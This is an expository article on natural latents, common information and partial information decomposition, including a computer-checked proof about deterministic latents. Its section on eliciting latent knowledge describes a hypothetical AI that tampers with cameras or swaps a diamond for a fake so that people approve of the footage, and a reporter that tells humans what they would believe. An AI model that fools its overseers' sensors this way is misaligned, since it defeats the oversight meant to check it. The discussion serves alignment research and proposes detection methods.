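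They also had a counterexample in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it until the factor had no upper limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but had attributed them to numerical error. After checking the new counterexamples, they put the chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory above 80%.

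Theorem 1 is unaffected. Neither its proof, which adds copies of R to a diagram, nor the four-step derivation above uses resampling. But there is no longer any assurance that working only with deterministic latents loses little.

Wentworth and Lorell repaired part of the resampling result in the comments under their post. They proved that forcing a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other produces a total error no greater than the sum of the two separate errors. However, their bound measures error from the original distribution, while the failed proof required error measured from the resampled one.

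Lorell took another route in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (October 2025). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their midpoint and averages the two results:

JS(P,Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The square root of the new measure behaves like an ordinary distance, so going from P to Q through a third distribution can't be shorter than going directly. The KL divergence lacks this property. Under the new measure, resampling reduces one redundancy error to zero and keeps each of the other errors below five times the sum of the original three.

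One commenter suggested that the change of measure helps because the KL divergence gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under the true distribution, and resampling can make those outcomes common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence counts a mismatch in both directions. But Lorell wasn't sure that it was the right measure of error for latents, and the bound in Theorem 1 is stated in terms of the KL divergence. The post also repaired only the resampling step, which left the full theorem unproved.

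### The theorem that a computer checked

Gillen and Harwood, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), looked for cases in which the best deterministic latent has a much larger total error than the best stochastic one. For two observables with two values each, the largest ratio they found between the two errors was about 1.82. With three values each, the worst reliable cases had a ratio of about 1.79. They had most of a proof for two-valued observables whose values are equally likely, but no proof for the general case.

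They also tried to prove the theorem by comparing stochastic latents with two simple kinds of deterministic latent. One is a constant, whose only error is the information that the observables share. The other is a copy of one observable, whose only error is the uncertainty about that observable given the other. The theorem would follow if every stochastic latent had errors at least comparable to the smallest of these. A commenter showed that this can't work in general, and the original notes of Maya and Tom are a counterexample. The notes share 2 bits and each has 1 private bit, so a constant has an error of 2 bits and a copy of either note has an error of 1 bit, but the pair (A,B) has no error.

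In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof of the general theorem. He had spent about a month getting AI models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

where C is the same number for every distribution. The proof gave C = 1771. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, describing it as unfit for human company, and said that he wanted a simpler one.

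Contributors to the discussion lowered C to 698, with the help of an AI model, and then to 96. One of them also reported a proof that C must be at least 1.948, slightly higher than earlier numerical searches had suggested. The same contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables, for weak redundancy, strong redundancy and every case in between, with a constant that depends on the number of observables.

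A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement is the one the researchers intended. Before the announcement, one reader had written his own formal version of the conjecture without AI help. He connected Lorell's proof to it with a small amount of extra code, and the result passed a checker that is harder to fool than Lean's usual one. A reader's AI model also rebuilt the 698 version from a clean copy and found that it relied only on Lean's standard axioms, although the repository's general theorem still had the constant 1771 at that point. These checks were done on work that predates the reported values of 96 and 1.948, which also came with Lean code.

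### Why the theorem adds the errors together

A stronger theorem that one contributor would have preferred is false. Under it, the deterministic latent would have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and its redundancy error would be at most a constant multiple of the stochastic one's. Another reader obtained a counterexample from Claude Opus 5 that uses only a noisy copy of a coin flip.

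Suppose Maya writes down the result of a fair coin flip and Tom copies it with a 10% chance of error. Their notes share 0.531 bits, and knowing either note leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. The stochastic latent equals Maya's flip with probability λ and is otherwise blank. If λ is 1%, its mediation error is (1 − λ) × 0.531, or about 0.526 bits, and its redundancy error is λ × 0.469, or about 0.005 bits.

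A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is too large. Every deterministic latent that isn't constant has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's redundancy error. In general the ratio is 1/λ, so it grows without bound as λ approaches 0.

The stochastic latent can use an extra random choice to reveal a little about the flip, whereas a deterministic latent must reveal either the flip or nothing. This difference matters little when the errors are added together, because the constant latent's total of 0.531 bits almost equals the stochastic latent's 0.530. The constant latent also becomes acceptable again if any fixed amount of extra mediation error is allowed and λ is small enough. The contributor accepted the counterexample and began exploring a weaker version.

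### What a constant of 96 is worth

With C at 96, a stochastic natural latent whose three errors add up to 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one whose errors add up to at most 0.96 bits. If the observables share only 1 bit, this guarantee is almost useless, because a constant, which carries no information, already has a total error of 1 bit. To guarantee a deterministic total of 0.01 bits, the stochastic errors would have to add up to no more than about 0.0001 bits. If the best possible C is near 2, as numerical searches suggest, a stochastic total of 0.005 bits would be enough.

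Carol's coin shows more clearly how weak the guarantee is. The stochastic errors of the bias add up to 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits, and a latent that records which of sixteen ranges the bias falls in has a total error of 1.32 bits.

The theorem shows that as the stochastic errors shrink to zero, so do those of the best deterministic latent, at a rate that doesn't depend on how large or complicated the observables are. For a particular concept, a researcher can get a much better bound by choosing a way to round the latent, measuring its redundancy errors directly and putting those into Theorem 1, which has no large constant.

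## When the human and the AI see different data or make different predictions

Every bound so far assumes that the person and the AI assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. In practice they have usually seen different data, and they may draw different conclusions even from the same data.

Theorem 1 can still apply when the person's model and the AI's disagree, because its proof uses agreement only to show that a concept redundant in the person's model is also redundant in the AI's. The theorem applies to any concept that is redundant under the AI's own probabilities, but the person can't check that from their own model alone.

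### An AI that has seen more

Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the chosen observables, so an AI can have many sensors that the person lacks, as long as both make the same predictions about the two notes. But extra information tends to change predictions. If the AI sees the first shared flip come up heads, it gives eight of the sixteen possible pairs of notes a probability of 1/8 each and rules out the rest, while the person gives all sixteen a probability of 1/16 each.

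The human's predictions have to match those the AI would make without its extra data, or equivalently the AI's updated predictions averaged over everything those data could have shown. Here, averaging the heads and tails cases brings every pair back to 1/16. If these predictions match, an exact redund survives the update. The AI may stop treating A as a latent, though, since A is now a known fact. An engineer who wants to recover (A,B) then has to look at the AI's data as well as its latents.

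Extra data can also give the AI more to explain. If it learns that the two private flips came out the same, it knows that the notes are identical, and its natural latent over them is the whole 3-bit note. That latent still determines (A,B), so the person's concept can be translated into the AI's terms. The reverse translation fails because (A,B) no longer determines the AI's latent, or even mediates between the notes.

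An approximate redund is less secure, because particular data can increase its redundancy error. The error can't grow when averaged over everything the AI might see, since more knowledge never raises average uncertainty. But an average error of 0.01 bits, for example, still allows for data that turn up one time in a hundred and leave a whole bit unknown.

### Different sensors

The person and the AI might instead watch a room through cameras in opposite corners, as two observers do in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*. The person's footage is X1 and the AI's is X2. A concept that the person can read from X1 is certain to be available to the AI only if the AI can also read it from X2. Such a concept is a redund over the two feeds.

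The game theorist Robert Aumann had already described the largest redund of this kind as the meet of two people's partitions. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) represents what a person knows as a partition, which sorts the possible states of the world into cells. The person can tell which cell the true state is in, but not which state in that cell is the true one. The meet is the finest partition that never splits a cell of either person's partition.

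One of Aumann's examples has four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4 here. Suppose the person can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the AI only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. The person can't tell 1 from 2, the AI can't tell 2 from 3, and the person can't tell 3 from 4. This chain connects all four states, so the meet has a single cell and the only redund is a constant. If the AI could also tell 3 from 1 and 2, the chain would break between 2 and 3. Both could then always tell whether the state was in {1,2} or {3,4}, so they would share 1 bit.

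When we mark rows and columns in the grid of notes, we follow the same chains. Each row is a cell of Maya's partition and each column is a cell of Tom's. The block labels identify the cells of the meet, which information theorists call the Gács–Körner common part.

Aumann used the meet to define common knowledge, which requires that both people know something, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without end. In state 1, the person and the AI both know that the state isn't 4. But the AI can't rule out state 3, where the person couldn't rule out state 4, so the fact isn't common knowledge. So two parties can know the same thing on one occasion without having a concept that both can always apply.

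Aumann's theorem is that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities are equal. The cell of the meet that contains the true state consists of whole cells of the first person's partition. The event has the same probability, q1, in each of those cells, so it has probability q1 over the entire cell of the meet. The same argument with the second person's partition gives q2, so q1 = q2.

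The two can come to share more by talking. In another of Aumann's examples, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Neither toss reveals the other, so the meet has one cell. Once they tell each other their estimates, each can work out the other's toss, and both arrive at 1/2. If each had tossed the coin four times, and one had seen three heads and the other one head, their estimates would again have been 2/3 and 1/3. A listener who didn't know how many tosses an estimate was based on would have learned less from it.

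Real camera feeds are noisy and incomplete. In the elephant example under *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, one camera shows the front and the other shows the back, and each image is compatible with many images on the other screen. The meet then has one cell, and shared concepts can only be approximate. If the feeds jointly follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the simplest latent that fully explains the correlation contains ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits that are missing from one feed and that the other would supply. This loss is 0.46 bits at a correlation of 0.9, where the feeds share 1.2 bits, and 0.50 bits at 0.99, where they share 2.8. It never exceeds half a bit, so it matters less as the feeds overlap more. Multi-view identifiability theorems in machine learning also concern what several views of one source have in common.

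### Predictions that differ slightly

In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell gave an example of two agents whose distributions are within a small KL divergence of each other but whose natural latents do not contain nearly the same information. They had hoped to show that this could not happen.

A channel takes in a random million-bit message, X1, and outputs another million bits, X2. If the channel works, X2 always equals X1. If it is broken, X2 is a random string independent of X1. The person is almost sure that the channel works and assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰ that it is broken. The AI is almost sure that it is broken and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ that it works.

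The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. Any message that arrives intact is about 2⁵⁰ times as probable under the person's distribution as under the AI's, and the ratio is reversed for any garbled message.

For the person, the message X1 is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and it can be recovered from X2 unless the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. For the AI, a constant is a natural latent. It is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is the information the AI expects the two ends to share, which is also about a billionth of a bit. Both errors are tiny, but the person's latent contains a million bits and the AI's contains none.

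If the message were a trillion bits long, the KL divergence would still be about 50 bits and the errors about a thousandth of a bit, but the latents would differ by a trillion bits. So no bound on that difference can be proportional to the KL divergence.

The post concedes that the two distributions are intuitively very different. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is close to its maximum of 1 bit. The agents could also settle their dispute by experiment, as *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out. Here they need only compare a few bits from the two ends. One mismatch proves that the channel is broken, while each match doubles the odds that it works. The AI starts at odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 against a working channel, so sixty matches in a row would bring it to about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

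One reader questioned whether latents should withstand small updates, since a single clever experiment can show which of two theories of the brain is correct and rightly change how neuroscientists describe the brain. A commenter also suggested that when two hypotheses are incompatible, people keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which applies, rather than blending them into one set.

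That suggestion works well here. A latent that equals the message if the two ends match, and is blank if they don't, mediates almost exactly, however likely the channel is to work. Its only redundancy error comes from not knowing whether the ends match, so the error is never more than 1 bit, and under the actual beliefs of the person and the AI it is far below a billionth of a bit. The person and the AI can share this latent and disagree only about whether it is blank.

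Wentworth and Lorell found a comparable latent by resampling each observable given the other. The agents still disagreed by about a million bits on how much information the latent contained, but they agreed to within about 100 bits on what each of its values implied about the message. Wentworth and Lorell extended this result to other pairs of distributions, but called the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

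They later proved a theorem about mixtures, which are weighted averages of several distributions over the same observables. Suppose one fixed rule assigns the latent's value from the observables. If the latent is approximately natural over a mixture, and remains so as the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. This follows immediately when the errors stay small for every choice of weights, because for each distribution, one choice puts all the weight on it.

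In the channel example, this test rejects both of the original latents. The message fails when all the weight is on the broken channel, and the constant fails when all the weight is on the working one. The latent that can be blank passes to within 1 bit. So the theorem can identify a latent that would still work if opinions about the channel changed, but it doesn't guarantee that such a latent exists in other cases or that the AI uses it.

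A second version assumes only that the errors have zero gradient as the weights change, and bounds each distribution's errors by the mixture's errors divided by that distribution's weight. This bound holds for redundancy, but for mediation a zero gradient at the current weights isn't enough. Suppose two fair coins always match under one hypothesis and always differ under another, and the hypotheses are equally likely. In the mixture the coins are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent, and the gradient of its mediation error is zero. But under either hypothesis alone the coins share 1 bit of information, so the constant's mediation error is 1 bit.

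If the person's and the AI's predictions are close in the ordinary sense, a small concept's redundancy error can be only slightly higher under the AI's distribution than under the person's. Suppose the two never differ by more than one percentage point on the probability of any event involving the observables. By a standard inequality, the redundancy error of a 1-bit concept can then be at most 0.09 bits higher under the AI's distribution. For a million-bit concept, the bound is 10,000 bits.

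### A concept from a mistaken theory

The person's model may also be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell expect the concepts of an old theory to carry over insofar as the theory "correctly predicted two parts of the world". The history of heat shows that one concept can meet this condition in some cases and fail it in others.

In the late eighteenth century, many scientists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. They thought that when hot iron is dropped into cold water, caloric moves from the iron to the water. The amount that moves can be calculated from either how far the iron cools (X1) or how far the water warms (X2). Modern physicists predict the same relationship between X1 and X2, but describe what moves as energy. The amount transferred is therefore a redund under both theories, so it carries over from the old theory to the new one.

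Caloric theorists explained the heat of friction by saying that grinding a metal squeezes caloric out of it. If so, the heat produced by boring a cannon (X1) should come with a matching drop in the heat capacity of the metal shavings (X2). Count Rumford reported in 1798 that boring could produce enough heat to boil water but left the heat capacity of the shavings unchanged. "Caloric released by the metal" is therefore a redund under the caloric theorist's distribution, but not under the distribution of anyone who knows Rumford's result, where X1 indicates a large release and X2 indicates none.

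An AI with a modern model has a latent for the heat, because the amount of heat can also be inferred from the work done by the horses that turned the machinery, but it has no latent that fits both measurements. Translating "caloric" as "energy" would work for the iron in the water but would make the old claim about the shavings false.

A caloric theorist couldn't have found the mistake by examining their own model, in which the redundancy was perfect. Somebody had to take both measurements and compare them. The size of the KL divergence wouldn't have helped either. If the theorist gave Rumford's result zero probability, the divergence from the AI's distribution to theirs is infinite, but it would also be infinite if they had ruled out an event unrelated to heat.

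### The camera and the diamond

In the caloric case, the relationship between the measurements never existed. An AI can also break a relationship that used to hold. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a hypothetical AI that controls a vault with a diamond inside. Its predictor uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for sequences whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

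Let X1 be the camera image and X2 be what someone would find on opening the vault. Normally, either one shows whether the diamond is there. Suppose the diamond is present half the time, and one run in a thousand has a fault that makes the camera show the opposite of the truth. The camera then leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there.

That figure is an average over ordinary runs, which are not the runs the AI's search selects. If the search selects an action that makes the camera show a diamond whether or not one is there, the image gives no information about the diamond, and the uncertainty can be as high as 1 bit. The chosen action works like the extra data in the first case above, except that the search can make a rare exception the usual outcome.

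Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install many independent sensors but didn't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool them all. If every sensor receives the same false picture, that picture is the natural latent over the readings. The diamond's location is still a redund over other parts of the world, such as the load on the pedestal and the contents of a robber's bag, but the person has no readings from those.

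The AI's model may well contain the diamond's location. In one of the report's simple examples, the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, so a function that checks every point can find the diamond. Obtaining that function is the hard part. Engineers could train a "reporter" to answer questions from the predictor's internal variables, using examples where people are confident of the answer. They want a direct translator, which reads the diamond's location from those variables, but they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

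If people label the training examples correctly, both reporters give the same answers on all of them, so the examples can't be used to choose between them. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where somebody has stolen it, and the human simulator gives the same answer in both.

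On the training examples, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" are isomorphic latents, so the uniqueness theorem correctly treats them as one. They differ only under the distribution that the AI's search creates. The theorem guarantees uniqueness up to isomorphism only relative to a distribution, so a person who tested the conditions on untampered footage has no guarantee about tampered footage.

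The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests checking why the diamond appears on camera. Researchers would first use training images without tampering to find the normal reason that the predicted footage shows a diamond. For each new case, they would then test whether the same reason still explains the footage. They would not have to identify the AI's variable for the diamond, but they would need training images they knew to be genuine and a way to distinguish tampering from harmless novelties such as a new light bulb.

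## Common information and other measures of shared information

Information theorists asked what two variables have in common decades before anyone wrote about natural latents, and they gave two different answers. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner looked for the largest variable that someone could compute from either one alone. In 1975 Aaron Wyner looked for the least information that a variable must carry to make the two independent. Gács and Körner were therefore measuring the largest redund, and Wyner the cheapest mediator:

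K(X1;X2) = max H(W), over every W with W = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

C(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;W), over every W that makes X1 and X2 independent

For Maya's and Tom's original notes, the pair of shared flips (A,B) is the best choice for both K and C, so each is 2 bits.

Both quantities have engineering interpretations, which Yu and Tan (2022) review in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*. Suppose Maya and Tom each have a long run of notes and want to produce the same random bits without talking to each other. K is the number of bits they can get per note. For Wyner's quantity, suppose two machines that can't communicate must print realistic pairs of notes, one printing Maya's and the other Tom's. Both machines can first read the same random string, and C is the number of bits they need from it per pair. A generative model with a mediating latent works like these machines, with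 the latent in place of the shared string.

### Two gaps around the mutual information

K is never more than the mutual information, and C is never less. Two identities show why. If W is a redund, then

I(X1;X2) = H(W) + I(X1;X2|W)

and if W is a mediator, then

I(X1,X2;W) = I(X1;X2) + I(W;X2|X1) + I(W;X1|X2)

The extra terms are the approximation errors from the natural latent conditions. The mutual information minus K is the smallest possible mediation error for an exact redund. C minus the mutual information is the smallest possible sum of an exact mediator's two stochastic redundancy errors.

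If an exact natural latent exists, both gaps are zero. Conversely, if K equals the mutual information, the largest redund also mediates, so it is a natural latent. If C equals the mutual information, some mediator has no stochastic redundancy error. Ahlswede and Körner's work, as Yu and Tan present it, covers this case. A latent with no stochastic redundancy error gives no information about the observables beyond the grid's block label, so it carries at most K bits about them. This mediator carries the full mutual information, so K must equal the mutual information.

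All three quantities are equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists, and this result is about fifty years old. Gács and Körner proved the half that concerns K. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) credits the full characterisation to M. Kaplan, whose observation Wyner reported in his 1975 paper. In Kaplan's version, the three are equal if and only if each variable consists of a shared part V and a remainder, and the remainders are independent given V.

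### A coin flip copied with errors

In the earlier example, Tom copies a fair coin flip from Maya with a 10% chance of error. Their notes have 0.531 bits of mutual information, but all four pairs of notes are possible, so the only redund is a constant and K is 0.

Wyner found the mediator that contains the least information about the notes in this case. It is a hidden fair coin that Maya and Tom each copy independently, with the same error rate a. Their notes disagree when exactly one of them makes a mistake, so 2a(1 − a) must equal 0.1, which makes a about 5.3%. The hidden coin then contains 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(a) = 0.873 bits of information about the notes, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Repeating the calculation for other error rates gives the following values in bits.

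| Tom's error rate | Gács–Körner (K) | Mutual information | Wyner (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 0.505 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maya's bit is also a mediator, but it carries a full bit of information about the notes, which is more than the hidden coin carries. Carrying less information doesn't make the hidden coin recoverable. If the AI uses Maya's or Tom's bit as its latent, 0.298 bits of uncertainty about the hidden coin remain.

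In this example, no mediator is determined by every other mediator, because it would have to be a function of both Maya's bit and Tom's, and only a constant is. The online post *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* proves that if such a mediator exists, the mediator with the lowest entropy is equivalent to it. The corresponding result for redunds doesn't need this assumption, because any two redunds can be combined into a third. If the redund with the highest entropy failed to determine another redund, combining the two would produce one with even higher entropy.

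### Why slight noise removes the common part

K depends almost entirely on which pairs of values are possible, rather than on how probable they are. *Maximum Entropy Functions* (Salamatian, Cohen and Médard, 2016) gives an example in which X1 and X2 each take values from 1 to 4. Values 1 and 2 occur only with 1 and 2, and values 3 and 4 only with 3 and 4, so K is one bit. If a 2 can also occur with a 3, however rarely, the two blocks merge and K falls to 0. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) points out that Wyner's quantity, by contrast, changes continuously with the distribution.

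More data doesn't make K positive for the noisy coin. Gács and Körner let the two parties use arbitrarily long runs and allowed a small probability that their results would differ, but the number of agreed bits per flip still goes to zero as that probability shrinks. If Maya and Tom each took the majority result of 1,001 flips to reduce the noise, their majorities would agree only about 80% of the time, whereas single flips agree 90% of the time. Grouping worked for Carol's coin because both of her batches reflected the same bias. Here each flip is independent of the rest, so a longer run doesn't reveal a shared value of that kind.

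Salamatian and colleagues relax the definition instead. They look for functions f and g that maximise H(f(X1)) while keeping H(f(X1)|g(X2)) at or below a chosen ε. Their purpose was to compress data from two sources by sending the common part once and having a helper send a few bits to correct mismatches. If the troublesome pair of 2 and 3 has a probability of 1%, the helper needs 0.08 bits per pair, and nearly all of the common bit is kept.

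Their solution is an approximate redund, so by Theorem 1 an AI whose latents mediate exactly can be missing at most ε bits of it. For the noisy coin, though, the relaxation allows only a constant when ε is below 0.469 bits and Maya's whole bit when ε is above that.

Finding the best f and g is a hard combinatorial problem, so Salamatian and colleagues propose a shortcut. They give each value of X1 and X2 a numerical score, chosen to make the two scores as strongly correlated as possible, and then split the values at a threshold. Standard matrix methods find the scores quickly. The correlation between the scores, called the maximal correlation, is 1 exactly when finite variables have a nonconstant common part. It is 0.8 for the noisy coin and 0.98 when the error rate is 1%, so unlike K, it distinguishes a nearly common bit from a barely related one.

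Another relaxation, which Karakasis and Saad attribute to Kleinman and colleagues, lets W be random but requires that both observables always give the same probabilities for it. This doesn't help with the noisy coin if the probabilities must match exactly. Every pair of notes can occur, so every note must give W the same probabilities, which makes W pure noise. In practice, Kleinman and colleagues train a neural network with a penalty for mismatched probabilities. This allows small mismatches, so the network can still learn something.

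### More than two observables

Adding observables can never increase K, because each new one must also determine the common variable, and can never decrease Wyner's quantity, because the latent must account for the dependence among more variables. Karakasis and Saad illustrate this with an example from Liu, Xu and Chen, which can be restated with three people and three coin flips. Each pair of people sees one flip that the third person doesn't, so each pair has 1 bit in common. All three have nothing in common in Gács and Körner's sense, but a latent needs all 3 bits to make what the three people saw conditionally independent.

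An AI that explains all three notes must therefore hold all three pairwise concepts, although none of them is redundant across all three people. Any two people's notes reveal all three flips, so the three flips together satisfy the weak form of redundancy and are a natural latent in the weak sense.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information is a number of bits, and often no variable corresponds to it. The noisy notes share 0.531 bits, yet nothing that both of them determine has any entropy at all. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a finer accounting, partial information decomposition, which splits what X1 and X2 reveal about a target T into four parts:

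I(X1;T) = R + U1

I(X2;T) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;T) = R + U1 + U2 + S

R is redundant information, which either source provides alone. U1 and U2 are the information unique to X1 and X2, respectively, and S is synergistic information, which only the two sources together provide. If T is X1 xor X2 and the sources are independent fair bits, all the information is synergistic. In general, the four unknowns have only three equations, so one of them, usually R, needs its own definition.

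For more sources, Williams and Beer defined a redundancy lattice. Each position in the lattice is a collection of groups of sources, and its value is the information that every group in the collection provides. Subtracting everything lower in the lattice from this value leaves the information specific to that position. Two sources give 4 positions and three sources give 18. For three observables, strong redundancy corresponds to the bottom position, where each source is its own group, and weak redundancy to the position whose groups are the three pairs.

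Williams and Beer also proposed a measure of R. For each value of the target, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about that value, then averages these minimums. Suppose Maya and Tom each flip a fair coin, and the target is the pair of results. Each coin provides 1 bit about every outcome, so the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though neither person knows the other's result. Harder and colleagues objected that this confuses "sameness of amount" with "sameness of information", as *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) recounts. They proposed that when the target is the pair of sources, the redundancy should equal the sources' mutual information, which is 0 in this example.

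Others think 0 is too low. If both coins land heads, Maya can rule out every outcome in which hers is tails, and Tom can rule out every outcome in which his is tails, so both can rule out tails–tails. A measure called shared exclusions counts what both can rule out. Here that leaves three of the four outcomes, so the shared information is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

The same two coins show why no definition of redundancy can have every property people want. Suppose the redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about the first part plus the redundancy about the second part once the first is known. If we describe the target as Maya's result followed by Tom's, the total should be 0, because Tom knows nothing about Maya's result and, once it is known, Maya can add nothing about Tom's. If we instead describe the target as whether the coins match, followed by Maya's result, the first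 part contributes 0, because neither person alone knows whether the coins match. Once that is known, each can work out Maya's result, so the second part contributes 1 bit and the total is 1 bit, even though the target is the same.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* states more generally that anyone who keeps this chain rule and wants an answer that doesn't depend on wording must give up one of two basic principles. The first is that a source with no information about the target shares none. The second is that two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

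*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) covers many such conflicts. In one example, the target is 1 only if two independent sources are both 1. If either source is 0, it reveals that the target is 0, and each source provides 0.311 bits about the target, so some researchers want to count part of this information as redundant. They can't do this and also require that independent sources have no redundancy about the pair they form, that redundancy never grows when the target is replaced by a function of itself, and that no part of the decomposition is negative.

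With three sources, the parts can sum to more than the whole. For example, any two of the bits C, D and C xor D determine the third, but neither does alone. There is therefore 1 bit of synergy about each, or 3 bits in all, while the whole system has only 2 bits of entropy. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) concludes from this kind of mismatch that researchers must relax the rule that the parts sum to the whole.

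Natural latents avoid most of this dispute because the redundancy condition requires each observable to determine a specific variable. In Maya's and Tom's original notes, the flips A and B each contain 1 bit of information, but the information is different, because H(A|B) is still 1 bit.

### Sufficient statistics and causal states

A sufficient statistic of Maya's note for predicting Tom's is a summary of her note that predicts his as well as her whole note does. The minimal sufficient statistic has the same value for any two of her possible notes that lead to the same prediction. It mediates between the two notes and is determined by Maya's, so it meets every natural latent condition except redundancy on Tom's side.

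We can therefore also test for an exact natural latent by finding the minimal sufficient statistic of each note for the other and checking whether the two statistics determine each other. In the original notes, both statistics are (A,B), so they determine each other. For the noisy coin, they are Maya's bit and Tom's bit, which disagree 10% of the time, so neither determines the other. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) shows that replacing the observables with sufficient statistics changes neither K nor C, so we can discard each person's private flips before looking for shared information. The information bottleneck, which researchers have used to study colour names, relaxes sufficiency by giving up some predictive information for a shorter summary.

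Causal states apply the same idea to time. In computational mechanics, a field that James Crutchfield helped to found, two histories of a process are in the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about its future. Consider a shop that never closes two days in a row. After each day it is open, the owner flips a fair coin to decide whether to open the next day. The causal state is whether the shop is open today, which has 0.918 bits of entropy. But the past and the future share only 0.252 bits, and the future doesn't determine the state, because the shop can open tomorrow whether it is open or closed today. The causal state is therefore the best summary for prediction but isn't a natural latent between past and future.

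### What was already known

Much of the exact theory of natural latents dates from the 1970s, including the largest redund, its uniqueness up to relabelling and the condition for an exact natural latent. The exact form of Theorem 1 also appears in passing in Yu and Tan's monograph. In an example where two variables contain a common part V, they observe that any W that makes the variables independent must determine V. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper lists five references, none of them to Gács and Körner or to Wyner.

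The two approaches differ partly in who chooses the latent. Gács, Körner and Wyner imagined an engineer who knows the distribution and picks the best W for a task. Wentworth and Lorell ask what must be true of a latent that an AI has already chosen, perhaps badly, in a model the human has never seen. Their converse, which considers every latent the AI might use, only makes sense for that question.

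The entropy bounds are more useful in practice than K or C. K is 0 for almost any noisy measurement. C measures how much information an explanation needs, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone else's explanation contains that explanation. For a particular concept with measured errors, Theorem 1 bounds how much of the concept the AI's latents can lack. The exact version of the step from stochastic to deterministic latents follows from the work of Ahlswede and Körner, but the approximate version remained open until Lorell's computer-checked proof in 2026.

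## Identifiability theorems in causal representation learning

The natural latent theorems compare two models, whereas researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, compare a model with the process that produced its data. They assume that hidden variables z, such as the positions and colours of objects in a scene, produce an observation x = g(z), such as a photograph. They also assume that g is unknown, and call it the mixing function because each pixel usually depends on several hidden variables. They want to know when a model that fits the observations must have recovered z.

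Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always predict different data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a bell curve and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation, so no number of tosses could distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

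### Rotated Gaussians

Suppose a scene has two independent hidden variables, s1 and s2, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (a standard Gaussian). One researcher explains the data with s1 and s2. Another uses

t1 = (s1 + s2)/√2 and t2 = (s2 − s1)/√2

which are the same two axes turned by 45 degrees. The joint density of s1 and s2 depends only on s1² + s2², and turning the axes doesn't change that sum, so t1 and t2 are also independent standard Gaussians. The second researcher's mixing function turns them back before applying g. Both models then predict exactly the same data, although knowing t1 still leaves half the variance of s1 unexplained.

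The two pairs determine each other, so they are isomorphic as wholes. The data leave open only how to divide the whole into individual variables. The shared coin flips had the same problem, since B and A xor B are independent fair bits that together carry the same information as A and B.

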